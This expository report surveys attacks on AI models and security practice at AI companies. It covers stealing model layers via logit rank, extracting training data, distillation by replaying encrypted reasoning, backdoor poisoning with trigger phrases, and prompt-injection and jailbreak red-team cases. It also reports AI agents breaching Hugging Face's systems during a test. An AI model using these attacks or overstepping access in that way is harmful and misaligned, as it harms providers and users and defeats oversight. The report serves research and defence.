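Their evidence is suggestive, and they said they couldn't yet prove the claim. One weakness is that the phishing data contains only pages on which the detector had low confidence. If a phishing page had been built to be misjudged with high confidence, like Carlini and Wagner's images, the detector would have passed it as harmless and it wouldn't have reached the researchers' sample.

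Researchers who defend worst-case testing reply that its purpose is to find weaknesses before attackers do. Athalye and colleagues held that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, so what they do today depends partly on which easy methods defenders have left open. The Cylance bypass, for example, would have worked just as well for a criminal as for the researchers who found it.

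Gradients may also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could find without them. The main attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. The study assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same procedure but try changes at random and keep the best, in which case gradients mostly save time.

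The argument for worst-case testing is weaker where an attacker can't experiment. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see inside a company's intrusion detector, which isn't designed to answer their queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. For these reasons, the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks a poor use of money in this field. It also says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, a claim it takes from earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search.

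A company deciding what to fix this year can reasonably start with the attacks criminals already use. This approach doesn't help someone selling a new defence, who has to show what happens when a capable attacker targets it.

### After ChatGPT

Most of this evidence dates from before companies widely deployed language models. Siva Kumar, Boenisch, Bieringer and their colleagues all published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as did Grosse and colleagues with their survey of attacks. Grosse and colleagues ran their survey on access a few months after the launch, but excluded people who only worked with tools such as ChatGPT. None of the six attacks in that survey was a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

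The figures on access are the most likely to be out of date. A public chatbot accepts free text from anyone who opens an account, so it belongs with the minority of systems in the 2023 survey that allowed many queries. The finding that many models take only a few dozen or a few hundred features clearly doesn't describe it. The observation that companies run systems made of many parts has probably become more important with products such as email assistants. The claim that attackers guess also fits jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and red teams inside AI companies have reached a similar view.

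The 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues adds little on these points. Its first part was a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals recruited through a university alumni board and a March 2023 conference. Five had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. The study reports that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. However, this correlation is based on answers to a question about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", which doesn't measure concern about attacks.

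In the second part, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two security puzzles. Twelve solved the first, which only required training a model. None solved the second, which gave them 15 minutes to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one product for another.

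## Stealing models, extracting training data and poisoning, 2016 to 2026

In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, few practitioners gave outsiders access to their training data, which made poisoning look much harder than model extraction. But the survey is a poor guide to companies that train language models on text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

### Solving for a model

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied the online services on which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML trained models for their customers. On Google's and BigML's services, customers could charge other people to query their models. Charging only makes sense if nobody can copy the model, since anyone with a copy can use it for free.

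The services returned a confidence value with each answer. In a logistic regression, a simple model that weights each of d inputs and turns the total into a probability, this value is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the curve:

log [ f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ] = w·x + β.

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant β, so d + 1 suitably different queries are enough to find them all. Suppose a model has two inputs. If (0, 0) returns 0.27, the log-odds are −1, so β is −1. If (1, 0) returns 0.73, the log-odds are 1, so the first weight is 2. A third query gives the second weight.

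Copying a model trained on a public data set took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The cost did not depend on how much data had been used to train the original.

The equations for a neural network can't be solved so directly, but the attacker can search for parameters that reproduce the confidence values, much as in ordinary training. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of tested inputs. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the input, need a different method. A tree's end points often have different confidence values, so if changing an input changes the value, the attacker knows that the input has taken a different path.

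The group tried these attacks on two live services, and all four copies matched the original on every input tested:

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

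The five researchers, all at universities, attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. They reported the attacks to the affected services in February 2016 and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference that year.

The obvious remedy, returning the answer without the confidence value, did not stop Tramèr and colleagues from copying models. They extended Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters to this case and got copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Each query costs a fraction of a cent, so the added expense may not deter anyone who wants the model.

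### The width of a language model

Earlier methods for exact extraction don't work on a large language model. They had succeeded only on small networks built from one simple kind of unit, and they relied on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) started with the network's last layer instead of its first.

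A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt p, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would come next. Just before this step, the network has condensed the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector g(p). The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W with l rows, one for each token, and h columns:

z = W · g(p) = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_h w_h,

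where w₁ to w_h are the columns of W. The list of scores z is l numbers long, but it is always a mixture of the same h columns, and h is much smaller than l. If h were 2, every possible list of scores would lie in a single plane. An attacker who had seen two different lists could write all later ones as mixtures of those two.

Now put the scores from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q. This gives Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors, and therefore

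rank(Q) ≤ h.

The rank counts the independent directions among the answers. It equals h once the attacker has at least h answers to sufficiently varied prompts.

If an attacker collects the scores for 3,000 prompts from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size h of 2,048, the resulting 3,000 lists of 32,000 numbers span only 2,048 independent directions, though in principle they could span 3,000. The attacker can see this from the singular values of Q, the matrix of scores, which measure how far the answers extend in each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. The first 2,048 values are sizeable. The other 952 would be exactly zero without rounding errors, but are tiny in practice, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop between consecutive values. With only 1,000 answers there would be no drop, and she would learn only that h is at least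 1,000.

The method found the hidden size to within one on five of six models whose details were public. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation also recovers the last layer, W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G. It splits Q into three matrices, U·Σ·Vᵀ, and U·Σ equals W·G. The attacker can't fully determine G from the scores, because a model with last layer W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹·g(p) would produce exactly the same scores.

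The researchers knew of no company that gave customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI and Google offered two seemingly harmless options. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a model to a fixed set of answers. An attacker could use the second option to raise a hidden token's score until the first showed its probability, then work out the original score.

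| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the last three layers, so those costs are estimates. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two figures for GPT-3.5.

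Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a single stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. But the hidden size hints at a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the layer theft alongside thefts of other components, such as a model's prompts. It also examines in theory when an attacker can efficiently copy a whole model, starting with the much simpler hidden Markov models of early language processing.

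Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and the other four were at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters and deleted the data afterwards. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable, including Google's PaLM-2. The paper gives prices for attacking OpenAI's models but no results or prices for PaLM-2, because only OpenAI had given permission in advance.

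OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Every fix has a drawback. Removing the option to adjust scores breaks legitimate uses, and adding noise to the scores makes the model less useful. Forbidding customers to adjust scores and see them in the same query makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. The researchers also showed that a company can pad the last layer with dummy dimensions to make a model look wider than it is. Finlayson and colleagues found the same flaw independently, which supports the researchers' argument that keeping quiet would not have kept it secret for long.

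### Copying by imitation

Carlini and colleagues left open whether exact extraction threatened companies more than distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Distillation doesn't recover the other model's parameters, and developers routinely use it on their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically distilling someone else's model without permission.

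The dispute became public in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its own step-by-step model, o1, but Fortune (2025) wrote that o1's visible answers might be enough to train a rival. It added that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

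In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

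After US agencies issued their own warning in September, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse the complaining companies of taking the data they trained on, which weakens any objection the companies make on principle.

OpenAI's account of 30 September 2026 describes a more technical attack. Its models record their reasoning as they work, and this record often contains more than the final answer, which makes it better training material. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the service sends the record to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns it with the next request, so the company doesn't have to store it. The model must be able to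 read the block, although the customer can't. The attackers moved blocks from one conversation to another and got a model there to write out the contents, without having to break the encryption.

OpenAI first saw this on 1 July, at low volume. On 24 and 25 July it counted about 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. It did not disclose which models the attackers had targeted or how often they succeeded.

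OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any "for security reasons". Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic made a similar accusation in September, reporting that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Like OpenAI, it described attackers replaying hidden reasoning in new sessions. Anthropic's report adds some support to OpenAI's accusation, though both companies compete with Moonshot.

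There is independent evidence that the flaw existed, but not of who exploited it. Researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the security company Snyk, identified in Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, as the campaign was beginning. They found that a provider's weaker model would write out the encrypted reasoning of its stronger one. They reported this privately to the companies and could no longer repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged the report. Their paper is dated 10 August.

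OpenAI banned the accounts it had identified, tightened its sign-up checks and stopped users from replaying another user's blocks. It also began to withhold output that might expose hidden reasoning, and shared its findings with government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The test rightly used attacks that adapted to the defence, but OpenAI ran it on its own product.

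It is less clear how much a rival gains from the hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on another model's work in programming and defensive security, one with the exact reasoning and one with only what users see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on the reasoning usually did better at the start. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and otherwise the other copy did better. A rival that has only what users see may therefore lose little. OpenAI still concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit how far dangerous skills spread. It says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

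### Recovering what a model has memorised

A model's answers can also reveal the text it was trained on. Carlini's earlier exposure test relied on secrets planted in the training data, so it was a tool for a model's owner. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, showed that an outsider could extract training text from GPT-2. OpenAI had released the model's weights but not its training data. The authors came from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities.

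The researchers repeatedly had the model continue short pieces of web text, picked out passages to which it gave unusually high probability, and searched the web for each one by hand. The attack works because a network gives unusually high probability to text it has memorised, and so tends to reproduce that text when it writes freely. It recovered about 600 passages, including one person's contact details. That was only about 0.00001 per cent of the training data, but more manual searching may have found more.

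In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this by automating the search. They combined four public collections of web text into one of nine terabytes and indexed it for fast phrase lookup. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared there word for word. Apart from quotations, news articles written after the collections were made shared no run longer than 25 tokens with them, so a match of 50 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The results are underestimates because the method misses memorised text that is not in the collection.

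Every model tested reproduced training data, and larger models reproduced more. In a billion tokens of output, the smaller of two LLaMA models from Meta produced about 628,000 different memorised 50-token strings, and the larger produced about 2.9 million. These counts are not directly comparable with the 600 passages from GPT-2 because they include overlapping strings, and a single copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them.

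ChatGPT at first seemed to be an exception. Only 0.02 per cent of its output matched the collection, compared with 0.85 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably similar OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to behave as a helpful assistant, which doesn't normally recite web pages. This extra training changed what the model usually wrote without erasing what its weights contained. The researchers found that a long, repetitive task could make the model stop behaving like an assistant, after which some of its output was copied text.

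With this method, $200 worth of queries recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. They included poems, computer code, research abstracts and the personal details of dozens of people. Nasr and colleagues estimated that a larger budget would yield more than ten times as much. They found no other commercial model on which the method worked, so the general lesson is that testing only ordinary conversations can miss leaks, since a company that did so here would have concluded that its model leaked almost nothing.

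The team found the flaw on 11 July 2023 but didn't realise at first that the strange output was training data. They reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Other people had noticed the same behaviour in early August and discussed it publicly, also without recognising the training data, so the wait kept only the explanation private. The team came from Google DeepMind and five universities. Eric Wallace, then at Berkeley, was at OpenAI by the time he helped to steal the last layers of its models.

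### Poisoning text and images from the web

In most academic papers on poisoning, the attacker controlled at least 10 per cent of the training data, but nobody controls that much of the web. Two studies examined how much data an attacker could realistically control and how much an attack would require.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with large image collections. Collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the websites have closed, and their domain names are for sale. A buyer can put new pictures at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards will get them, although its makers checked the originals. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M,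 about 40,000 images, for $60. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors in image models by poisoning an equally small share of their training data.

Their second attack exploits timing. Some collections use copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the copy is made, and the copy will keep the edit even if a volunteer removes it from Wikipedia minutes later.

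The researchers worked at Google, Nvidia, the security company Robust Intelligence and ETH Zurich. They told the maintainers of all ten collections they had studied, and six adopted the proposed fix. It involves publishing a digital fingerprint of each file so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed. Downloaders who use it also reject pictures that a website has only resized. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the timing problem.

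In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote it. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. In that text they included documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish in response to a certain trigger phrase.

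At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not reliably enough. The number needed did not grow in proportion to the training data, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of it. A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the additional clean text contains little to contradict what the model has learned about it.

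Gibberish does little harm and is easy to measure, which is partly why the researchers chose it. The experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a much larger model something subtler, such as inserting a weakness into the code it writes, or that the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. An attacker would also have to get the documents past a company's data filters. Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result might encourage people to try such attacks, but argued that defenders stood to gain more, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the company can inspect them afterwards.

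## How security teams inside AI companies work, 2021 to 2026

Companies that train large language models now employ people to attack those models, protect them and watch how customers use them. Nearly everything the public knows about this work comes from the companies themselves. They choose which tests and figures to publish, and outsiders can check very few of them.

### Four jobs

People often call all of this work "red teaming", but it includes four different jobs:

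| Job | Question | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on attacks | What new kinds of attack are possible? | A paper, or a new test |
| Testing before release | How could this product fail? | A list of weaknesses for its designers |
| Building safeguards | What would stop this attack? | A filter, further training or a restriction |
| Watching for misuse | Who is abusing the product now? | Banned accounts and warnings to victims |

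If the product is an email assistant, a researcher might discover a new way to hide instructions in a message and try it on several companies' models. A tester would find out whether it works on this assistant and what a thief could steal with it. An engineer might then make the assistant ask the user before forwarding anything. After release, an analyst would look for accounts whose owners seem to be practising the attack on their own inboxes.

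OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the work by stage. During research, staff confine models to isolated test environments, or sandboxes. Once employees begin to use a model, staff test its behaviour and monitor it closely. When customers get access, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has published one of the fullest accounts of testing before release. Its AI red team, founded in 2018, began with ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on older kinds of model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Of these products, 45 per cent were applications and features, 24 per cent were models on their own, 16 per cent were plugins and 15 per cent were copilots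 (assistants built into other software).

In 2021 Microsoft's team mostly tested the security of applications. It still does, but it also increasingly looks for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Microsoft calls these "responsible AI" harms, and a separate office helps the team define them.

The team describes every test in the same terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that summarises a user's email:

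| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | An email with hidden instructions to show the user a link |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
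| Impact | The resulting harm | The user clicks, and loses data or installs malware |

Microsoft's testers label their methods with entries from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues where possible. Biggio and Roli's threat model assumes an attacker, but the actor in Microsoft's model may also be an ordinary user who gets a harmful answer by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than giving the same answer to someone who worked to get it.

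They draw eight lessons from the operations:

1. *Consider what the system can do and where people will use it.* The team starts from a possible harm and works back to ways of causing it. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, doesn't need testing with instructions written in base64. A model that summarises patients' records can do more damage than the same model helping a novelist.
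2. *Simple attacks often work as well as gradients.* In one operation, testers wrote prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data and used them to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data. They wrote all the injections by hand.
3. *Red teaming is not benchmarking.* A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models on known harms, and other teams at Microsoft run those. The red team also looks for harms that nobody has listed. For example, it connected a language model to speech software to see whether the result could run a spoken scam without human help.
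4. *Automation covers more ground.* The team can no longer test so many products entirely by hand.
5. *People remain essential.* Some answers need an expert to judge them, or someone who knows the culture in which people will read them.
6. *Responsible-AI harms are common but hard to measure.* To look for gender stereotypes in an image generator, testers asked for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.
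7. *Language models make old security problems worse and add new ones.* Outside researchers reconstructed encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of their tokens, which only a safer way of sending the data could prevent. Designers should also assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output at all, including any private information it has been shown.
8. *The work never ends.* The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft repeated a cycle of attack and repair over many kinds of harm.

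The second lesson supports the claim, which the Microsoft paper cites from Apruzzese and colleagues, that real attackers don't compute gradients. But the lesson is evidence of what works for Microsoft's testers, who chose their own methods, and not of what criminals do.

### What PyRIT automates

PyRIT is a Python toolkit that the red team built for its own operations and released for free. A tester sets an objective, such as getting a chatbot to help with a scam. PyRIT supplies prompts, has a language model write variations on them, and can convert them into various encodings. It then sends them to the target and has another model score the replies. It can also run ready-made strategies such as Crescendo, which works up to a forbidden request over several turns. The attacking model may be a powerful model, such as GPT-4, without its usual restrictions.

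Testers need to repeat prompts because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 50 attempts on average. A tester who tries it once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 200 independent attempts, that chance falls to 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. Repeated attempts also let the tester estimate how often the failure occurs, which helps a product team decide how urgent it is.

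Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automatic scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, where the team has called in specialists. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic reported similar problems in a November 2026 paper. A model used to score answers may rate longer ones higher, or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning.

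People also choose which risks to test, design attacks that run through several parts of a product, and decide what counts as harm. Testers read a lot of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need ways to step away from it and mental health support.

### From test to repair

Only one of the paper's five case studies includes a repair. In that study, testers looked for conventional flaws in outdated components of an application that used generative AI to process video. They scanned the services behind the application and found an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. They made a malicious playlist file and uploaded it as a customer might. The service's reply contained details of internal resources that no customer should see.

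Security specialists call this flaw server-side request forgery. The attacker can't reach the company's internal network herself, so she gets the video service to send requests there. The product's developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg. They also moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which limits the damage if somebody finds another flaw.

Neither the attack nor the repair involved a learned model, so a red team that tested only the model would have missed the problem. The cause and the fix were also clear.

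Another case shows how much harder it is to fix a weakness in a model. Testers checked whether a model that accepts both pictures and text would give instructions for illegal activity. It usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they wrote it across an image. They attributed this to insufficient safety training. A software update can't remove such a weakness, and the paper doesn't report whether further training did.

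The red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the staff and budget to deal with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe the red team as having any power to stop a release. People who didn't build a product have less reason to overlook its faults, so this separation has advantages, but the product team may not act on a good report if it has other priorities.

### Who can hold back a model

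OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* explains how the company makes decisions about the most serious risks. Staff test whether a new model has reached a High or Critical level of dangerous capability, for example in cyberattacks. OpenAI can release a model at the High level only after safeguards have made the risk small enough. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

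In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* then reported that the company had temporarily slowed its work to strengthen monitoring and containment. The Astra results were one reason, and another was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July.

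Internal tests can therefore delay a model that a company wants to finish. But OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can change the rules. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI builds its safeguards in layers, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists restrictions on access, training that steers a model away from harmful requests, and systems that detect and block unsafe activity. Outside specialists then test all the layers together by attacking them. For agents, models that take actions as well as answer questions, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes additional monitoring meant to catch harmful actions quickly.

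Kumari reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams. In its documentation for the Gemini models, the company assesses harmful content separately from advanced capabilities. Nvidia has an AI red team of data scientists and people trained in breaking into computer systems, who examine the company's machine-learning products.

Anthropic splits the work between two groups. Its Frontier Red Team studies what dangerous people could do with a model, while its Safeguards group builds protections and looks for misuse. Both need to know how a model behaves over a long conversation. Kumari describes an example from Anthropic's November paper in which a user asks a series of questions about helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic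 therefore has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

The same paper objects to scoring models by how often they refuse. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on such a test but fails to direct people to the help they need. To find out whether a safeguard works, testers must also count the legitimate requests it blocks.

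### Watching for misuse

Analysts who monitor a released model can see some of what attackers actually do, whereas testers have to guess what they will try. In September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious use of its model Claude. By Anthropic's account, hackers sponsored by the Chinese state were using it to break into around 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) describes how the hackers divided the operation into small tasks and persuaded Claude that each was innocent.

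Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and passing information to the authorities. At the busiest point, the attackers' software made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could match. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect this pattern, but an analyst who looks at everything an account has sent may notice it even if each request seems reasonable.

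A small number of the break-ins had succeeded by the time Anthropic closed the accounts, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Anthropic said afterwards that it had extended its detection and built better classifiers to flag malicious requests, so analysts' findings also feed into safeguards. It published the attackers' methods to warn other companies. Only Anthropic had the full records, so outsiders largely had to trust its account of what Claude did and who was behind the break-ins.

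Security teams also have to monitor the computers on which their company develops its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them. Some alerts trigger a limited automatic response, but people make the decisions with serious consequences. This is conventional network security done with new tools, and it helps protect model weights from theft.

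### Bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. It extends coordinated disclosure by giving people a financial reason to wait before publishing. The company pays only for results, so it can draw on far more people than it could employ.

OpenAI raised its bug bounty payments in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It still pays up to $100,000 for exceptional cases, and bonuses can now raise that to $172,000.

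Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the calculation. A flaw in a recent feature multiplies the payment by 1.30, and a high-quality report multiplies it by 1.15. A researcher at the top of the loyalty scheme gets a further bonus, which must also be 1.15 to produce the published total:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

Few reports will meet all these conditions. The increase in ordinary payments probably matters more, because the old payments were low. According to Punto Informatico, the company Parameter Labs had received only $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. Such a flaw could be worth far more to a criminal, though most researchers wouldn't sell it to one.

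Anthropic runs two bounty programmes, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes. One pays for technical flaws in the company's systems. The other is invitation-only and pays for universal jailbreaks, which get round Claude's safeguards in general rather than for a single request. The programmes attract people with different skills and lead to different repairs.

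In October 2026, under the first programme, Cathedral, a young security company founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting service DOGE, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Its researchers had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through business software Anthropic had bought from other companies in less than 12 hours. The agents reached internal messages, meeting transcripts and salary information.

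Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. The company also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it cut off the intruders' access the same day.

According to a Washington Post article relayed by Inc. Russia, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as is usual in the industry. Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

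Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic disputes that outsiders got in through a supplier's software, though Cathedral, which sells security services, had good reason to make the break-in sound dramatic and Anthropic to make it sound minor. The attack was a conventional one, and a team that only tested Claude for jailbreaks would not have found it.

### Contractors and government testers

A month later OpenAI hired Cathedral. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would join its next "security sprint", a short period in which many staff drop other work to find and fix flaws. The researchers would use OpenAI's own models to attack the company's defences. The announcement includes no results.

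OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas in an earlier sprint. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* puts their number at a quarter of the company's product engineers. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

According to OpenAI, people or agents had to work out which reports of possible flaws described the same one, and 37 per cent were duplicates. Agents then tried to reproduce each flaw on a running copy of the software and succeeded for 19.5 per cent of the findings. Some of the other attempts failed because the copy didn't run properly, not because the flaw was a false alarm. Each confirmed flaw also had to be matched to the team responsible for that piece of software. At first people had to find these teams one by one. Agents later proposed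 a team, and staff accepted 90.6 per cent of the proposals.

At OpenAI, agents wrote all the patches and people reviewed important changes. The company later withdrew 0.53 per cent of the patches. Follow-up checks showed that some patches engineers had approved were not yet running everywhere. A flaw stays open until the corrected software is in use, so a count of approved patches would have overstated the progress.

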